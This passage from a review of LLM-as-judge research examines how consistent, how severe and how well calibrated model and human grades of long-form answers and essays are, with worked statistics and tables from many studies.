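Physicians took 239 seconds on average to grade a whole answer and 460 seconds to grade its sentences. To save time, the researchers tested grading only three sentences per answer. The resulting scores correlated with scores from all six sentences at above 0.8, and physicians' scores for correctness and risk disclosure varied less than their whole-answer grades did.

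That correlation is high partly because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the grades of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.7 ($\sqrt{3/6}$) with the average of all six. Three sentences may be enough to compare systems over many answers, but they are risky for judging one answer, because if one of six sentences is false, a random choice of three will miss it half the time.

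The researchers also gave both sets of instructions to GPT-4o. On the three-level scale, sentence grading made it agree with the physicians more on correctness and risk disclosure but less on relevance. When the researchers combined the sentence grades into yes-or-no verdicts, it agreed with the physicians less on all three qualities.

GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This comparison favours the model because it uses the physicians' average grade, which is steadier than any one physician's. Bologna and colleagues recommend LLM judges only as a supplement to experts.

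### Earlier evidence from summaries

The argument for grading in small pieces came largely from work on summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three people rated the faithfulness of each summary as a whole, and three people judged whether each clause was faithful, which gave a score equal to the share of faithful clauses. With clause-by-clause grading, the standard deviation between graders on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for one set of story summaries and from 11.8 to 7.3 for one set of biomedical summaries.

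The two sets of ratings in the story comparison differed in more than how much text graders judged at a time. The whole-summary ratings came from an earlier project, whose graders had helped create the dataset and used a scale from 1 to 100. Krishna and colleagues hired new people to judge the clauses.

Averaging also reduces the spread even when graders disagree about individual clauses. Suppose each grader marks 20 clauses at random, with an 80% chance of calling each one faithful. Their scores would have a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20}$, or about 9 points, not far above the observed figures. So the narrower spread alone isn't enough to conclude that graders agreed about which clauses were unfaithful.

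A separate test gives better evidence of that. The researchers altered 50 clauses to make them false and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Graders classified 93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.71. Highlighting passages in the source that might support each clause didn't help. Kappa was 0.64 when software chose the passages and 0.63 when the researchers did.

Krishna and colleagues warned that their results might not extend to coherence or to whether a summary covers the important points. Bologna and colleagues found that agreement on relevance dropped, which supports that caution.

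### How a confident tone affects factuality grades

Asking for a separate grade for factuality doesn't ensure that graders judge it separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers whether model-written texts contained each of ten kinds of error. Agreement, measured with another chance-corrected statistic, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are much easier to spot.

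As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly called these texts irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor opinion of the texts overall seems to have influenced their answers about the facts.

Hosking and colleagues then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts than for cautious ones. The instructions could also have changed the true number of errors, since cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the crowdworkers' labels needed to be compared with the researchers'.

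The researchers who assigned the labels were testing the hypothesis, so their labels are not an independent standard. The graders were non-specialists judging models from 2023, and experts may be harder to sway. But the result suggests that a confident tone can lead graders to make the same mistake.

### Yes-or-no criteria

A checklist also divides the grading, but by requirement instead of by sentence, so it can cover things that an answer leaves out. *Autorubric*, a software framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), sends each criterion to an LLM judge in a separate request to reduce how much one judgement influences another.

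Rao and Callison-Burch used it to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash as judges of research reports. The 931 criteria came from a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research, whose designers had rated each criterion's importance. Both judges applied every criterion to reports from three systems, producing 2,793 pairs of verdicts.

| Importance of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
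|---|---|---|---|
| Nice to have | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| Supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| Core | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agreed least about minor details, so giving these less weight should make the total score more stable. But they agreed no better on core criteria than on supporting ones. On the core criteria for reports by Gemini Deep Research, the system both judges ranked first, kappa was only 0.31.

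Disagreement also varied with the content of the criteria. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that required critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, but on only 14% to 15% for criteria that required a list or depth. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords, and the groups for lists and depth were small, so these differences are only suggestive.

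Judges can differ in severity even on a yes-or-no criterion. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude marked it as not met. The gap between the best two systems was statistically significant with Claude as judge but not with Gemini.

The wording of a criterion can also make human and LLM graders disagree. In a test on chemistry exams, one criterion was that the student "partially explains" a relationship, and a separate criterion covered a full explanation. The LLM judge matched the human grader's verdict on the partial explanation for only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where the human had not. The LLM may have applied the criterion literally, so that a full explanation also counted as a partial one.

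### Two verdicts or three

Some checklists have a middle option for criteria that an answer meets only in part. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three LLM judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts about 12 research reports. To meet each criterion, a report had to cover a particular relationship between two topics, so the benchmark measures comprehensiveness. The judges chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". The researchers measured agreement using all three options, and again after counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

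| LLM judge | Macro F1, three verdicts | Macro F1, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

Merging verdicts makes agreement easier because every exact match remains a match and any disagreement between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" disappears. The judges graded with three options, so the table can't show how they would have graded if the instructions had offered only two. It does show that the number of options can change which judge looks better, since DeepSeek trails Qwen with three verdicts but beats it with two.

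Using only two verdicts makes the score less informative, because a report that partly explains every relationship now gets the same zero as a report that mentions none of them. The two-verdict results are reasonable evidence that the judges can recognise full coverage, but they don't show how well the judges distinguish partial coverage from none.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar contrast in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion for factual accuracy. On four qualities graded on scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Only one criterion used a yes-or-no format, so the lower exact agreement could be due to the qualities themselves as well as the number of levels.

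### Removing contested criteria

A benchmark's designers can also raise agreement by removing the criteria that cause disagreement. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten systems on 104 real financial questions, such as why a company's profit had fallen. LLMs used the reports to generate 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three LLM judges then applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed about every report. This left 3,687 criteria, about a quarter of the original set.

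This test is very strict, because one dispute about one report is enough to remove a criterion. In a sample of 4,052 verdicts on single reports, the three judges were unanimous 84.8% of the time. If reports were independent, only 19% of criteria would survive all ten ($0.848^{10}$). Some disputes may be accidental. When the researchers ran the same judge three times, its verdict changed in 9% of cases. Verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight (10.0%) and least often on criteria about following instructions (6.9%).

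Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts grade the same sample of 4,052. When the analysts all agreed with each other and the models did too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. This supports using the models to apply criteria that everyone finds clear.

The models were much less useful for finding criteria that divide experts. They were unanimous on 569 (61%) of the 940 verdicts on which the analysts split. The full filter would catch more of the divisive criteria because it requires unanimity on all ten reports, but agreement between models is a poor sign that experts agree.

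Removing contested criteria can also change what the benchmark measures. Suppose three graders apply ten criteria to two reports on whether to invest in a company. Six criteria are about whether the report includes particular facts, and the graders always agree on them. The other four are about whether the analysis is convincing, and the graders always split two to one.

| | Report A | Report B |
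|---|---|---|
| Factual criteria met | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Graders who say "yes" to each analysis criterion | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average score on all ten criteria | 77% | 73% |
| Average score without the contested criteria | 83% | 100% |

When graders split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees. Average agreement on all ten criteria is therefore (6 × 100% + 4 × 33%) / 10, or 73%. Removing the four analysis criteria raises agreement to 100% without any grader changing their mind, but the benchmark then measures only whether a report includes the right facts. This puts report B ahead, even though most graders found report A's analysis more convincing.

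Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible and useful for telling reports apart, which doesn't prove that each one is correct. Their ranking of systems barely changed when they removed any one of the three judges and filtered the criteria again. A more demanding check would rank the systems by majority vote on the 10,763 criteria the judges disagreed about. If that ranking were different, the filter would have removed qualities on which the systems really differ.

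The researchers also removed 1,087 criteria on which every report for a question got the same verdict, almost always "yes". This left 2,600 criteria and made the systems easier to tell apart, but it lowered the best system's pass rate from 70% to 59% on the same reports. The final scores are therefore better for ranking systems than for deciding whether a report is good enough. Benchmark designers who need scores for both purposes could keep the contested criteria and report them separately, or let graders select every rating they consider defensible.

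## Repeated grading by the same language model

The HealthBench data contain no repeated grades by the same physician. A language model can easily grade the same answer again, though, and researchers have done this many thousands of times.

### Why the same input can get different grades

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token $i$, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

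$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user can usually set. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge has a 60% chance of writing 4 as its grade and a 40% chance of writing 3. Two runs would then give different grades 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a 4 to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

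If the judge writes feedback first, two runs can diverge long before the grade. One might begin by praising the answer's accuracy and the other by noting an omission, so the two grades are then based on different feedback.

The output can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Companies that host models process many users' requests together, and the size of these batches can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable.

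Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as a judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed that determines the random draws, but the model's grades still varied between runs. They note that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical output under these settings.

At a temperature of zero, the judge in the example above would always write 4, whether the probability of a 4 was 60% or 99%, so its consistency doesn't mean it is more certain. Repeated grades can therefore show the model's correctness distribution for an answer only at a higher temperature, and the width of that distribution depends partly on the temperature the researcher picks.

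### How often verdicts change

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across each model's three runs on two tasks.

| Model | Choosing between two chatbot conversations | Judging whether a summary is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.51 | 0.63 |
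| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.79 |

In one task, the judge compared two conversations from MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups, and could prefer either one or declare a tie. Even Qwen3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. This task is closer to grading long-form answers than the other, which required a yes-or-no verdict on short summaries, mostly of news articles.

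The models also scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. DeepSeek and Qwen3 were consistent when they regraded coherence and faithfulness (factual agreement with the article). All three models had poor consistency results for fluency (the grammar and style of individual sentences). The kappa paradox may partly explain this if nearly every summary got the same fluency score.

Running the judges up to ten times didn't noticeably change alpha, as expected, since alpha measures how well single runs match each other, however many there are. On the yes-or-no task, however, taking a majority vote of three runs raised Qwen3's accuracy against human labels from 79.4% to 80.6%, and DeepSeek's from 69.8% to 72.3%.

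Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling, by setting the temperature to zero, hurts accuracy. The drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run, which is no more than the typical variation between runs, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for voting.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions. The questions ranged from factual knowledge to writing and coding, so some probably had long answers, but the paper doesn't report results for long and short answers separately. Each model judged every pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at a temperature of 0. The flip rate is the share of runs in which a model's verdict differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

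| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. At a temperature of 1, the median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 mini, but each model exceeded 20% on eight questions. The chance that two runs differ is higher than the flip rate. If a judge picks one answer 86% of the time and the other 14%, two runs differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

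Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips at a temperature of zero to the way OpenAI's systems compute the output. However, the order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, so a judge sensitive to order could change its verdict even if its output were repeatable for identical input. Separating the two causes would require repeated runs with the order fixed.

The same models also scored each answer from 1 to 10, again 50 times. A single score typically fell about 0.6 points from the average for that answer, while the average gap between the two competing answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. One score per answer is therefore too few to tell which of two such close answers is better. About 45% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs, but this share is high partly because nearly all the answers were good, averaging more than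 9 out of 10, so their quality varied little.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much better repeatability than Haldar and Hockenmaier did, using a temperature of zero. Sixteen models, including several released in early 2026, chose between the same pairs of answers at least three times. On a measure where 1 means perfect repetition, the models averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The lower temperature probably explains some of the improvement, but the two studies also used different models.

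### Repeatable grades can still be wrong

Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable model that Norman and colleagues tested, at 0.992, but also the most biased by the order of the answers. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, answers in one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge unaffected by order.

A model can score answers consistently and still disagree with human graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores were on average 23 points higher than those of nine human graders, and their correlation with the human average was only 0.28.

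Dalerci and colleagues found that when GPT-4o mini repeatedly graded the faithfulness of the same answer on a scale from 0 to 1, its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.043. When three different models graded the same answer, the standard deviation was 0.100. Depending on which quality they graded, the spread between models was two to four times the spread between one model's runs.

Some of the differences between the models' grades reflected different standards. GPT-4o mini graded faithfulness the most harshly of the three on 90% of the answers, because it rejected a causal claim unless the source stated the link explicitly. Llama 3.3 70B accepted claims that a reader could infer. Repeating the grading more times would measure each model's standard more precisely, but it can't determine which standard is right.

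### Twelve models marking the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on long-form answers. The study had 12 models from four companies mark 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people marked each essay. Every model marked each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, except for one model that became unavailable before the English essays were marked.

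Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select only the striking results. But the dated record of this plan is in Sunkavalli's own files, and the public copy appeared only after data collection, so readers partly have to trust the stated order of events.

ENEM graders give five scores of up to 200 points each, for a total out of 1,000. The table shows seven of the 12 models. The typical error, which gives large errors extra weight, is the root mean square difference from the human score after averaging three runs.

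| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ in severity by 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores are almost equal. All 12 correlations fall between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 would be chosen if the highest correlation were the criterion, and it does rank the essays slightly better than Qwen3. However, its scores are much too low, and its typical error is 50 points larger than Qwen3's.

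The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and each essay has only one set of scores from an unidentified grader, so how harsh any model is by the real exam's standard is uncertain. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human scores, because it is a difference between models that marked the same essays.

In each of the four ASAP sets of English essays, the two human raters' average marks differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. The human raters had been trained in a common standard, which the models did not have beyond their prompt.

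A model's severity also depends on the task and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest model on the Portuguese essays but near the middle on the English ones, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest. Asking for one overall score instead of five changed some models' severity by more than 100 points. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order of the models mostly intact (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). A correction for severity that works for one prompt may be wrong for another.

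### What averaging repeated grades can remove

The repeated runs let us separate the three kinds of noise that Borgohain and Mariathas could not fully separate for physicians. The shares below come from Sunkavalli's variance estimates for the Portuguese essays and exclude differences in the essays' quality.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise: some models are harsher overall | 4,048 | 42% |
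| Stable pattern noise: models react differently to particular essays and topics | 3,716 | 39% |
| Occasion noise: the same model gives the same essay different scores | 1,877 | 19% |

Averaging more runs reduces only the occasion noise, which is less than a fifth of the total. If a model's average score for an answer is wrong by $b$ points, and its individual scores have a standard deviation of $s$ around that average, the typical error after averaging $n$ independent runs is

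$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model scores an essay 80 points too low on average, and its scores across runs have a standard deviation of 40 points, close to the audit's average of 43.

| Runs averaged | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sqrt{80^2 + 40^2}$ | 89 |
| 4 | $\sqrt{80^2 + 40^2/4}$ | 82 |
| 16 | $\sqrt{80^2 + 40^2/16}$ | 81 |

The first three extra runs reduce the error by about 7 points, and the next 12 reduce it by less than 2. No number of runs would bring the error below 80. Repeated grading helps estimate how much a model's own grades vary and makes their average steadier, but it doesn't remove the model's bias.

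Statistics that measure only repeatability can make a model look excellent regardless of how severely it grades. Sunkavalli's dependability measure divides the variance between essays by the sum of that variance and the variance between runs. It reached the planned target of 0.80 with a single run for nine models and with two runs for the other three. The measure doesn't account for severity, so even Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the target with a single run.

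Lowering the temperature has a similar limit, because it makes a harsh model's grades more consistent but leaves them harsh. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model, but none of the 11 models tested became more than 9 points harsher or more lenient on average.

### Calibrating with essays that people have graded

A user can correct the model's severity by having people grade a few essays, calculating the average difference between the model's scores and theirs, and subtracting it from the model's later scores. Sunkavalli tested this correction on essays that were not used to calculate it.

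| Human-graded essays used | Typical error, averaged over the models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Thirty essays provide nearly all the benefit of 100, but the remaining error is large. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical error was 243 points and the average difference from the human score was 189. Removing that average difference exactly would still leave an error of $\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2}$, or 153 points. Most of that comes from disagreement over individual essays, and some may come from errors in the human scores.

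Ten essays are slightly too few because of the same 153-point spread. An average difference over ten essays has a standard error of about 48 points ($153/\sqrt{10}$), compared with 28 points for 30 essays and 15 for 100.

Calibration matters most for decisions that depend on the score itself. Suppose the pass mark is 600. Before calibration, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's, and 1% passed only on Nova Lite's. After calibration on 100 essays, these shares were 10% and 16%. The two scores still gave different results for 26% of the essays, which is far too many to let the model's score determine who passes.

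Subtracting one number also assumes that a model is equally harsh on weak and strong essays. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern would appear with any second grader, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the first grader marked too generously. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the models with the other rater. The pattern remained clear in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth. Users would have to check whether it occurs with their own essays before correcting for it.

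### The halo result and its reversal

When graders score several qualities of an answer separately, their general impression of it can influence every score. This is called the halo effect. It could explain why the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported extra factual errors in irrelevant texts. If a judge had a strong halo effect, the scores for factuality, coherence and comprehensiveness would mostly reflect one opinion, even though they look like three pieces of evidence.

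Good writers often do well on several qualities, so related scores don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then measured the halo effect as the correlation between the prediction errors. The measure rises if, for example, a grader scores an essay higher than predicted for both grammar and argument.

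On the Portuguese essays, the models' average was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the human raters of two sets of English essays. This just met the study's criterion for saying that models show more halo than people, but the two groups had marked different essays in different languages using different rubrics. When Sunkavalli had the models score the English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, the human raters showed more halo.

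| English essays | Median for the models | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second comparison is fairer, but it doesn't establish that models show less halo than people. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models, so the measure depends heavily on which graders are included. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved.

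In a separate test of six inexpensive models, asking for each score in its own request, as Autorubric does, lowered the median halo measure from 0.31 to 0.16. The measure fell for five of the six models.

### When a new version replaces the judge

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same company on the Portuguese essays. A positive change means the newer model is more lenient.

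| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They had no consistent direction, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the second group's average score would be 133 points lower even if both groups wrote equally well. That is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores.

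In four of the five comparisons, updating the model changed its agreement with human scores as well as its severity. Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, in which case the usual checks would have missed the shift. It is still easier to look for the shift directly by having both versions grade the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

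All the models ran on one hosting service, so the software that runs them may have caused some of the shifts. The shifts affect anyone who relies on the scores in the same way, whatever the cause. Hosted models can also become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through the study.

### Which versions of GPT-4 are still available

Many of the best-known studies of LLM judges used GPT-4, and OpenAI has been withdrawing versions of that model. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as of August 2026 and a later list of upcoming shutdowns that OpenAI published in November. After a model shuts down, developers can no longer use it through OpenAI's standard API.

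| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 |

Two preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo also had shutdown dates in March or October 2026. The November list no longer includes any of the models due to shut down in October, which suggests they were shut down as planned. As of early December 2026, only the versions in the last two rows remain generally available. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

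Most researchers therefore can't repeat the original GPT-4 grading studies with the same judge. They can't increase Huang and colleagues' three GPT-4 grades per answer to fifty, for example, so the shape of GPT-4's distribution of correctness grades for those answers will remain uncertain. Anyone with the saved grades can still reanalyse them. Grading the answers again with a newer model would test whether the conclusions hold for another judge, but if the grades changed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was an error in the original study or a difference between the models.

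The January shutdown also covers models used in newer work, including both judges in Yagubyan's study, the judge in Dalerci and colleagues' benchmark, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI compared with physicians in HealthBench. Researchers who want more repeated grades from these models have to collect them before then. But anyone with suitable hardware can keep copies of Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges and run them again.

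## Agreement between LLM judges and human panels

LLM judges became popular largely because of a result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). People and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbots' replies to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This suggested that developers could replace a human grader with a model without any loss of quality.

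Both figures exclude ties, and the researchers also counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the replies. The figures could therefore exclude many of the pairs that were hardest for GPT-4 to judge. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

Some of the pairs were also easy to judge. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the comparisons with at least three human votes. In the 52 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-13B, a small model, most people preferred GPT-3.5 79% of the time. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the majority 77% of the time, so a judge that always chose GPT-3.5 without reading the answers would have agreed slightly more often.

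Other early studies found problems with GPT-4's scores. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with native speakers in eight languages and found that it tended to give higher scores. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered texts to damage particular qualities and found that LLM judges, including GPT-4, confused one criterion with another.

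### Long answers of similar quality

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) compiled a benchmark of 7,649 comparisons between long answers to 1,625 questions, some from Reddit and some from Chinese exams. They deliberately paired answers of similar quality, such as exam answers with close marks or Reddit replies with similar numbers of upvotes, which makes the test harder than choosing between a weak model and a strong one.

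The human graders checked which points from an expert-approved reference each answer contained, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. They based this choice on both factuality and comprehensiveness. Coherence mattered little because nearly all the answers were fluent.

The table shows how often several methods matched the human choice in an earlier version of the benchmark, with 7,323 comparisons.

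| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| Word overlap with the reference | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Auto-J, a small model trained for grading | 66.8% | 51.9% |

In Chinese, GPT-4o did barely better than a rule based only on length. None of these models is recent, so today's best judges may do better.

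Human disagreement doesn't fully explain such low figures. Two people graded each pair independently and reached a kappa of about 0.65, which would mean they agreed on about 77% of pairs if the three outcomes were equally common. But they had practised on 35 examples until they were 90% consistent, so people without this training might agree less.

Ties explain more of the gap. GPT-4o recognised only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese, the best results among the seven models Fan and colleagues compared on ties. If a fifth of the English pairs were ties, for example, GPT-4o would have had to match the human choice on about 75% of the rest to reach 61.7% overall. A judge that nearly always picks a winner can be fairly good at spotting the better answer and still do badly when people think two answers are equally good.

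Jahan and colleagues tested LLM judges on a sample of their 1.3 million human preferences, which don't include ties. GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each matched it 68% of the time. A simple statistical model also reached 68% using only nine automatic scores for each answer, covering qualities such as grammar and completeness.

The 69% figure is hard to interpret because nobody measured how often two people would agree on the same pairs. About 70% of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The researchers inferred that readers preferred a comment if it had more votes than an earlier one, but readers may also vote for a comment because it is funny or because they share the writer's opinion.

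In the simple model, the weights were 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and 0.05 for factuality. The low weight for factuality is only weak evidence that people care little about truth, because the automatic tool that scored factuality may have missed errors, and forum readers often can't check an answer's claims.

The LLM judges had faults that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. In 4.7% of the testable sets of three answers, GPT-4o preferred answer A to B and B to C, but C to A. Gemini did so in 15.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell by about a tenth when the researchers made small spelling changes that left the content of the answers the same.

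### Agreement on separate qualities

Results for separate qualities come mostly from summaries, which are shorter than most long-form answers and easier to check against a source. SummEval, a widely used benchmark, contains 1,600 summaries of news articles, each given scores from 1 to 5 by three experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two openly available models with the experts' median scores on 320 of these summaries. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

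| Quality | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the article (faithfulness) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance (keeping the important content) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency of individual sentences | −0.42 | −0.11 |

Relevance is the closest of these criteria to comprehensiveness. The two models agreed moderately with the experts on every criterion except fluency, where agreement was worse than chance. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their rubric contributed to this, because it asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

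The judges' internal activity seems to contain better information about fluency than their scores do. The researchers trained a small statistical model to predict the experts' scores from each judge's internal activity, and its alpha for fluency was 0.56 with Gemma and 0.60 with Qwen. But the small model had learned the experts' scale from 1,280 graded summaries, while the judges were given none. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting how severely the judges score, as in Sunkavalli's calibration of essay scores.

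### Why a pooled label favours the judge

To decide whether an LLM judge is as good as a human, researchers often compare the judge's agreement with a pooled label to the humans' agreement with each other. This favours the judge, as it did in Bologna and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with physicians, because the pooled label is steadier than one person's grades.

Suppose that each grade is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error both have a variance of 1, and different graders' errors are independent. One grader's scores then have a variance of 2, while the mean of $n$ graders has a variance of $1 + 1/n$. The only thing they share is the true quality, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

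$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + 1/n)}}$$

| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One human with another | $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2}$ | 0.50 |
| One human with the mean of two others | $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.5}$ | 0.58 |
| A judge no better than a human with the mean of three humans | $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1.33}$ | 0.61 |

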